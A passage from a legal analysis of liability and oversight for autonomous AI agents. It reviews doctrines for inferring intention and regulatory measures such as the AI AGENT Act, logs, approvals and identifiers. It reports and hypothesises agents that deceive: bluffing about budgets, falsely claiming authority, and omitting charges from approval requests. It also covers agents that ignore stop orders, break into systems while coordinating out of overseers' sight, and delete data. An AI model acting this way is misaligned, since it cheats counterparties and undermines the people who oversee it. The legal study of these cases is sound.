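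In the other experiment, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The buyer's agent had instructions to keep the cost down and obtain the source code, while the seller's agent had instructions to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Every negotiation ended in agreement, often on terms that appeared in neither agent's instructions. The agents also bluffed by making up budget ceilings and cost constraints, although nobody had told them to.

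The negotiations are the more useful result for a court, because a company that knows about them can't easily claim to be surprised when its own negotiating agent lies about a budget. The server experiment is weaker evidence about wrongdoing. None of the obstacles was an order to stop, and an agent that works around a missing file won't necessarily disobey its manager. The British replays, in which Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit prohibition, are better evidence on that point. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built and ran both the negotiation and server experiments and made the first evaluation of the results, with little human steering. Gervais and Nay see this as further proof of autonomy, but it also means that an AI system helped to judge how purposeful AI systems are.

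### An agent that keeps buying

Suppose the manager discovers that her purchasing agent split its chair orders, and she withdraws its budget. On Monday she cancels its payment card and messages it to buy nothing more. The agent still has an older instruction to furnish a meeting room. When its card fails on Tuesday, the agent asks for 30 days' credit from a supplier that has filled its orders for months, states that it is authorised to buy, and orders six desks for $2,400. Nobody pays, and the supplier sues the company for the price and for deceit.

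The supplier can probably recover the price without discussing the agent's intentions. The company had let the agent buy from this supplier for months, and the supplier had no way of knowing about Monday's message. Deceit is harder to prove because it depends on what somebody knew. The manager knew the agent had no authority, but she didn't know it had claimed any.

The evidence of autonomy is strong here, because nobody suggested that the agent ask for credit. Its persistence looks purposeful if it read the message and then looked for a way to pay without a card, but would look more like a fault if it had submitted a card that no longer worked forty times. If the message never reached it, its statement to the supplier was an honest mistake, however persistent the agent was. A deceit claim depends most on whether the agent had the information that made its statement false, but the five factors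 don't include this.

The other factors support different conclusions. The agent wrote to the supplier as the company's buyer, which invites reliance, but no one designed it to win people's trust the way a companion chatbot does. Office furniture is a low-risk field. The log may show each step, but perhaps nobody can explain why the agent disregarded the message, and Gervais and Nay would count that opacity in favour of treating its conduct as intentional. This is odd as evidence of purpose, since inexplicable behaviour in a person is normally a reason to doubt that he meant it. They argue from fairness that a victim shouldn't lose because a system is too obscure for anyone to prove what a human intended. Reliance and context also concern whether somebody ought to answer for the harm. Only autonomy and persistence help much in judging whether the agent was pursuing something.

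If the court found intention, it would attribute it to a company whose manager had tried to prevent the purchase. An employer can similarly be liable for an employee's fraud even if it had forbidden the conduct, but there the employee intended to deceive, and the law only attributes his intention to the employer. With the desks, the court would first have to infer the intention from the five factors. The factors also don't divide the loss between the company, which let the agent keep its email account, and the developer, whose model ignored an order to stop. Gervais and Nay say only that responsibility should depend on what each party controlled.

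To apply the factors, a court would need the agent's instructions, the limits on its authority, and a log showing whether it had processed Monday's message. The company can produce these if it kept them. If it can't reconstruct what its system did, Gervais and Nay would let the court draw conclusions against it. Evidence of why the agent acted is harder to get, because a model's written explanation may not give the real cause. Experts could replay Tuesday's events with the message worded more clearly and see whether the agent still buys the desks. They would need the same version of the model, so the developer would probably have to cooperate.

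Gervais and Nay do not extend their approach to criminal guilt, because they reject the idea of a guilty mind in a system that nobody can meaningfully blame or punish. Instead they would ask whether the people who deployed the system were reckless, and would treat a deliberate refusal to test it as a sign that they knew of the danger. That would help with offences that require only recklessness, but not with the hacking statute, so it would not close the gap in the OpenAI case.

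### Conscious or functional

In *Minds, Machines, and the Law*, Chatterjee and Fromer (2019) ask whether a legal rule about a mental state requires its conscious side, which is how it feels, or its functional side, which is what it does. Pain, for example, feels unpleasant and makes a person pull their hand away from a hot stove. In humans the two sides normally occur together, so lawmakers have never had to say which one a rule requires. But a machine might have the function without the feeling. Even the philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program can't produce understanding, accepted that a machine could behave exactly as if it understood.

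Chatterjee and Fromer think courts should consider each legal rule separately and ask what it is for. Their main example is volition in copyright. They argue that copyright liability can't depend much on consciousness, because the singer Michael Bolton was liable for subconsciously copying an Isley Brothers song. They also imagine an internet in which a person replaces every computer, copying each message by hand and passing it on. Under the reasoning in *Cartoon Network*, everyone in that chain would act volitionally, while the computers on the real internet, which do the same job, would not.

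Chatterjee and Fromer suggest that the relevant function for copyright is the ability to pause, judge whether the material is likely to be protected, and decline to copy it. An ordinary photocopier can't do this, but a more advanced system might, and its provider would then be directly liable for its copies, just as it would be for an employee's. This would stop a company from escaping direct liability by replacing its staff with machines. They also consider a stricter version, in which the system must be able to recognise fair use, and in 2019 they thought such a machine "remains far off". Current language models can at least work through the arguments about fair use, so some of them might now meet even the stricter version.

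This evidence is fairly easy to obtain, because an expert can give the system protected and unprotected texts and see whether it can tell them apart and refuse to copy the protected ones. A court doesn't have to discover what the system was pursuing on a particular day. On this approach, Perplexity's answer engine would be a much better candidate for direct liability than DistroKid's file converter. The main drawback, which Chatterjee and Fromer acknowledge, is that if the ability to refuse creates liability, a developer may prefer to build a system that can't refuse anything.

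Under one proposal's tentative general rule, consciousness may matter when the law treats an actor as a holder of rights or as someone who deserves punishment, while how the actor functions may be enough when the law is only protecting other people. A civil claim for deceit protects other people, so an AI purchasing agent's functional knowledge that it had no authority could count against the company using it. Criminal fraud carries punishment, so it might still require a conscious person.

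### Reading the developer's choices from the design

In their proposal, "Operational Agency", Mukherjee and Chang use a system's characteristics as evidence about the people who made and used it. The goals the system was built to pursue are evidence of their intention, its ability to predict outcomes of what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards of how much care they took.

Mukherjee and Chang return to their example of a system that is asked for a market report and launches other agents to copy protected material. Suppose the developer's documents show that it rewarded the system for speed and gave legal checks a lower priority. The developer's testers had warned that the system found unlawful copying to be the quickest route, and the system's log recorded a high risk of infringement before the system carried on. The only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites. Mukherjee and Chang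 would draw a diagram linking the developer, the user and the agents, and mark each link as heavy, moderate or light according to how much it contributed to the harm. The developer's link would be heavy. The user's would be light if he only asked for a report, but heavy if he told the system to get round a competitor's access restrictions. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm and the safeguards were sound, no one would be at fault.

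This approach deals with the question of who should pay better than the five factors do. In the case of the desks, a court would compare the developer's tests of whether the model obeys late instructions with the company's decision to cancel the card and leave everything else running. But Mukherjee and Chang accept that the weights are only labels for a judgment that a judge or jury still has to make.

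Their best real example is the litigation over RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. The US government alleged that the software used the landlords' confidential data, and that the company made them justify any departure from its recommendations. If that is right, the software's design is good evidence of what its makers wanted. A judge allowed a private lawsuit to continue, and by November 2025, 27 landlords had agreed to settlements totalling $141.8 million.

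A general-purpose agent's design rarely reveals intention in this way, because its developer trained it to be useful at thousands of tasks and the user supplied the goal. Mukherjee and Chang would also treat developers as knowing the risks described in their training data. That standard is too broad, because a model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every known crime, so nearly any harm would count as foreseeable. A specific warning in a log is much better evidence of knowledge, although a warning that no one read suggests carelessness more than knowledge.

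Most of the documents exist, and a court can order a developer to hand them over. But in American courts a plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before getting them, and until then he may know nothing about the system's training or tests. Mukherjee and Chang concede that, even with the documents, some new behaviour may be impossible to trace to a particular design choice.

### Judging the risk instead

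Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that AI agents don't have intentions in the way people do, so a rule that depends on intention might give immunity to whoever uses them. They would replace the search for intention with objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. They don't regard the programs themselves as the responsible actors. In copyright, they would give an AI company a safe harbour under fair use if it had made enough effort to reduce the risk of infringement, so that courts wouldn't have to consider every output.

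Gervais and Nay cite this article as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that a machine without mental states can't have intentions and that responsibility must always lead back to a human. Both proposals end with a person or company paying, so they disagree less than that phrase suggests. They differ when everyone was careful. If the manager had revoked all the agent's access and tested the shutdown, and the agent had still found a way to order the desks, Ayres and Balkin's approach would probably clear the company of wrongdoing. A court using the five factors could still find an intentional deception and attribute it to the company, perhaps with punitive damages, though it is hard to see what the company would deserve to be punished for.

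The evidence for an objective standard is the easiest to get. A court would ask what the company knew about such agents, what precautions were available, what they cost and which ones the company took. Judges and juries answer such questions in ordinary negligence cases, and none of the answers depends on why the agent acted. But a judge can't substitute reasonableness for intention when a statute says "intentionally". Legislators would have to rewrite the hacking statute or add a new offence. A victim who sues for carelessness instead of deceit may also recover less, because the law limits negligence damages for financial loss.

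### Making the agent a legal person

Supporters of limited personhood would make the AI system itself answerable, without necessarily giving it human rights. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant separately, so an AI system could make contracts and face sanctions without getting a vote. A court could then seize its operating funds or order its software shut down. Other proposals, which Mukherjee and Chang summarise, would treat an advanced system somewhat like a company and require it to carry insurance. Its human creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not adopt the idea.

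The main objection is that the people behind the system would use it to avoid liability. Suppose the purchasing agent were a separate legal person with $500 in its account. The supplier could win its case over the desks and still lose $1,900, while the company kept the furniture. A court can't imprison the agent, and its owner could abandon it and start another.

This result isn't inevitable. Human employees are legal persons, but their employers still have to pay for many of the wrongs they commit at work. A statute could make the agent liable in addition to the company, or require enough insurance to cover the agent's debts. But if the company is liable anyway, suing the agent adds little, and legislators can make a company buy insurance without making its software a legal person.

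Historical precedent also offers less support than it seems to. Corporations and Hindu idols have long been legal persons, and New Zealand gave the Whanganui River that status in 2017. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that these persons have always acted through human officeholders, who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent, by contrast, can act by itself, and there may be no identifiable human in the responsible position.

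The case for personhood is strongest when nobody is behind the system, as with a program that pays its own server bills after its owner has died. The shield objection is much weaker there, because no one is left to protect. A court wouldn't need evidence of intention, but it would need to know which system caused the harm and where its money was. A ship is a single object that officials can hold in a harbour, but software can exist in many copies, and a court can't seize anything unless somebody controls the servers or the keys to the system's account. Leibo and colleagues suggest official registration or a cryptographic identity. Both would work well for systems whose owners cooperate, but an abandoned system may never have been registered. The court might do better to find the company hosting the system and order it to switch the system off.

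## Oversight that keeps an agent's acts traceable to people

Most AI agents have a person or company behind them, but a court needs records to find out who that is and what they allowed the agent to do. In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require such records from agents that shop, post and manage accounts for consumers.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 21 July. The bill went to the commerce committee and has not become law. A discussion draft from June, also titled *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), describes a "custodial user agent" as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform for her "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Under the draft, platforms with more than 50 million American customers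 would have to give these agents an interface, and anyone offering such an agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before using it.

Suppose a shopping agent buys a $900 camera and the customer says she never wanted one. If she documented her authorisation, a judge can check whether it covered that shop, cameras, and purchases of $900. Because she could revoke it, the judge can also ask whether she tried to, and when the shop found out. The draft would require the FTC to write rules for passing revocations on promptly, and would require agents to keep "real-time records" of what they do for the user.

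The agent must also follow the user's directions, meet the user's reasonable expectations, and act with ordinary care. No contract can waive these duties. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply. The draft attributes a "pattern or practice" of violations to the provider, but a single unwanted camera probably wouldn't qualify as one.

The bill would supply better evidence for disputes, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that it doesn't settle when an agent's purchase binds the user, or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The law firm's example is a user who asks for a good hotel in New York and gets one that costs much more than she expected. The records would show that she set no price limit, but not whether she has to pay. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), the FTC would lead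 a working group on preventing harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake".

### Limits on authority

A manager can limit an agent with written instructions or by restricting what its passwords and payment cards allow. A written instruction is good evidence of what she authorised, but it is a weak control because a model may ignore it, as the British replays showed. A $500 monthly cap on a card holds whatever the model does. If the instruction was narrow but the access was broad, as with PocketOS's token, the instruction helps her show that she intended no harm, but the access is evidence that she was careless.

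A private limit on an agent's spending doesn't usually protect the company against a seller who didn't know about it. The draft would have the government's standards institute find or develop standards for digital credentials that state what an agent is permitted to do. If a seller's system can read that an agent may spend $500 but accepts an order for $1,200, the seller can hardly claim to have relied on the agent's authority. But a seller who can read the limit may also raise the price to $499. A safer credential would confirm only that a proposed order is permitted.

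### Approval before irreversible steps

Asking a person to approve every action an agent takes quickly becomes useless. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and its manager spends ten seconds on each, she spends more than half an hour a day on approvals and probably stops reading the requests.

Approving only irreversible steps is much less work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents running on the company's models and classified 0.8 per cent of them, about 8,000, as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate the manager would see one or two requests a day. The rate is likely to be higher for a purchasing agent, because nearly half of the actions in the sample were software engineering, where people can often undo a change.

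The agent should not decide which steps are irreversible. The deletion at PocketOS showed that it is better to put this check in the system that receives the command. Checking steps one at a time can also miss a harmful series. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal by Deven Desai and Mark Riedl that agents should explain their plan to users before acting. If the agent then keeps to its plan, this would help with the office chairs, where the three small orders look suspicious only when seen together.

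### Agent identifiers

Five days after Hugging Face announced the July break-in, OpenAI said the agents were its own. An identifier could connect an agent to a company, as a number plate connects a car to its registered keeper, but it would do little about agents that are breaking in. It is more useful in ordinary commerce, where a website can refuse an agent that doesn't identify itself.

Websites could also use identifiers to shut out competitors' agents, and Amazon has already blocked Meta's. The bill therefore combines identification with a right to nondiscriminatory access. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill envisions a separate "door" for agents but does not address agents that work through the user's own browser, as Comet does.

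An identifier also has to lead to the right person. Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. If the agent that finds a former colleague's password in an old email uses it, the wholesaler's computer would record an ordinary, successful login, whether or not anyone had validly authorized it. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties every agent to an identified legal person.

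The Senate draft would help trace agents' acts to people, since it counts someone who runs an agent purely for himself as a provider who must register. That might discourage anonymous operators like the one in the matplotlib case. But registration is a condition of using the large platforms' interfaces, so an unregistered provider's agent could still publish an attack on a small blog.

### Logs

A useful log records the instructions in force, the credentials the agent used, each action, and any approval and what the approver saw. It can't reliably record why the agent acted. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) warns that dependable explanations of an agent's reasoning are not yet available, and that it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of several interacting agents. She thinks the law could still advance the technology if institutions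 had the capacity to enforce it.

The Hugging Face intrusion suggests how large the problem can get. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that METR's follow-up investigation found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them carried out the attack. A log that followed one agent at a time would have missed most of the coordination. Because all the agents belonged to OpenAI, nobody had to reconcile the records of several companies.

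Tracing an agent's acts also depends on how long companies keep logs. The EU's AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, according to INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Anthropic found its January incident only after the July review, so a developer that deleted all its logs after six months might have missed it. The Senate draft lets a user direct her agent to delete records, which protects her privacy but could also let her destroy evidence that she had used the agent to cheat a seller.

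### A person who can stop it

Naming someone who can halt an agent identifies who could have prevented the harm, but only if that person had time to act. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was probably too fast for a supervisor watching the screen, and only a limit or a required confirmation could have helped. The intrusion into Hugging Face went on for days, so someone could have stopped it if an alarm had alerted them.

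Courts may soon have to decide how much monitoring of AI systems is enough. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

### The European and Singaporean rules

The AI Act divides oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it, called the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it "in a safe state". The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training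 and authority", and to support them. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) explains that a deployer that discovers a risk must inform others and suspend use.

According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into other products, following an amendment in July 2026. They cover only high-risk uses, such as employment and credit decisions, so an agent that rejects job applicants would qualify, but one that buys chairs probably would not. The Act's definition of a deployer, which VDE quotes, excludes personal, non-professional use, so a customer who uses an agent for their own shopping has no duty to supervise it.

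Singapore's government published a framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026, and it isn't limited to high-risk uses. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's access to tools and data in advance, and to choose checkpoints that require human approval. It also covers testing, monitoring, and what users need to know to use an agent responsibly. The framework suits the purchasing agent better than the European rules do, but it is voluntary, so nobody can be fined for ignoring it. A claimant might still cite it to show which precautions a careful company would have taken.

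*Effective* oversight is hard to define, so the European text may be less strict than it looks. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a lack of clear standards for judging whether oversight works or whether overseers understand a system well enough. IAPP reports that some firms point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart can identify the supervisor, but it doesn't show that she saw the agent's work or could have stopped it.

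### Whether people really supervise agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval of each action unless the user turns the requests off. Anthropic's study found that new users let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had used it about 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary.

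That is plausible, but an interruption isn't always supervision. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of cases). In another 17 per cent, it was because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. The figures also don't show whether anybody was watching during the other 91 per cent of experienced users' turns. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

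Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. Humans appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as finding unknown security flaws, so human supervision seems least common where mistakes are hardest to spot. Overall, 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a human in the loop. Anthropic treats this figure as an upper limit because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

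Claude partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions, which it does more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent has no reason to ask about a mistake it doesn't recognise.

Anthropic opposes laws that would require approval of every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily improving safety. It sells agents and so has an interest in the answer, but its figures support its case against such a broad requirement. The figures are a much weaker argument against requiring approval for the 0.8 per cent of actions that people can't undo.

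### Elish's warning and the replies

Elish's "moral crumple zone" is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator who takes the blame protects the technology and its makers instead. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over in an emergency.

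The manager who clicks 200 approvals a day could end up in the same position. Better records could make Elish's problem worse, because the manager's name is on every order and the log makes her look like the person in charge, even if she had ten seconds to judge each one.

One reply is to give the supervisor real control, as the European rules on training and authority try to do. Artzt and deVadoss propose a stricter test, under which oversight counts only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop an act before it does harm. When assigning responsibility, they would also start with whoever delegated authority to the system. In the manager's case, that may be the executive who connected the agent to the payment card and set the number of approvals.

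But not every supervisor should be excused on these grounds. Vasquez, the Uber safety driver, could have kept her eyes on the road. Supervisors who were never held responsible would have less reason to pay attention. A court can hold a negligent supervisor and the company that designed her job each partly responsible, much as the Florida jury did with the driver and Tesla.

### When a click shifts the liability

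*Cartoon Network* and *Amazon v. Perplexity* both attributed the disputed act to the customer. These rulings give companies a reason to require a user's click before every risky act. MP3tunes, for example, could have asked its customers, "Add cover art?" The software would have copied the same pictures, and the customers would have known no more about who owned them, but the company could have argued that the customers had ordered the copies.

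This is a prediction based on incentives, not an established practice. Still, Wilson Sonsini's advice to avoid direct connections to websites shows that lawyers already draw lessons for product design from such cases. California's AB 316 wouldn't prevent the manoeuvre. The Senate draft would do more, because users couldn't waive an agent's duties to them through any form of consent. But those duties protect users, so they would do little for a copyright owner or a hacked website.

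Courts could give a click weight only when it reflects a real choice. They could ask what the screen showed and whether the user could have refused that step without stopping the rest of the task. The Cablevision customer's click would easily qualify, because she knew which programme she was recording. Someone who clicks "Allow the agent to continue" has learned almost nothing about what the agent will do next. Ignoring clicks altogether would be a mistake, because companies would then have less reason to build approval screens that people can understand.

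The user may also not know whose interests the agent is serving. The Regulatory Review describes how a developer can configure a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with it, using instructions the customer never sees. A customer who approves the agent's choice has therefore not approved that preference. Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" because they influence the agent without fitting agency law's usual categories.

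### One purchase through two agents

Suppose the office manager's agent buys a printer with help from a sourcing company's agent. Both companies keep logs.

| Time | Event | Whose log shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 9.00 | The manager lets her agent spend up to $400 in total on one printer and use the sourcing company | Office |
| 9.02 | The office agent passes on the task and the limit | Both |
| 9.04 | A seller offers the printer for $380, or for $290 with a year's ink subscription at $25 a month | Sourcing company |
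| 9.05 | The sourcing agent requests approval for "printer, $290" | Both |
| 9.06 | The office agent approves | Both |
| 9.07 | The sourcing agent accepts the offer with the subscription | Sourcing company |
| 10.15 | The manager sees the seller's confirmation and revokes the permission | Both |

The printer and the ink subscription cost $590, which is $190 over the office's $400 limit. The purchase looks proper from the office's log alone, because the office's agent approved a $290 printer. The manager had authorised a printer, but the sourcing company's log shows that the request for approval left out the ink subscription, so nobody at the office authorised it.

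She could not have stopped the order because she first saw it more than an hour after the sourcing agent placed it. But the sourcing company could have made its software report recurring charges, and the office could have required its agent to see the seller's full terms before approving anything.

The seller can probably enforce the contract, even though the ink surprised the office. That might change if a credential had shown the seller the $400 total. The office would then have a good claim against the sourcing company for the $210 above the printer's price, minus whatever the ink is worth to the office. Under the Senate draft, the manager's express permission to use a second agent would make that agent subject to the same duties as the first.

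The log should also include the sourcing agent's standing instructions. If the agent was instructed to prefer subscriptions because the company earned a commission on them, the omission looks much less like an accident. If the manager had clicked "approve" herself at 9.06, the sourcing company would say she had agreed to the deal. Her best answer would be a record of the screen, which listed a printer for $290 but didn't mention ink.
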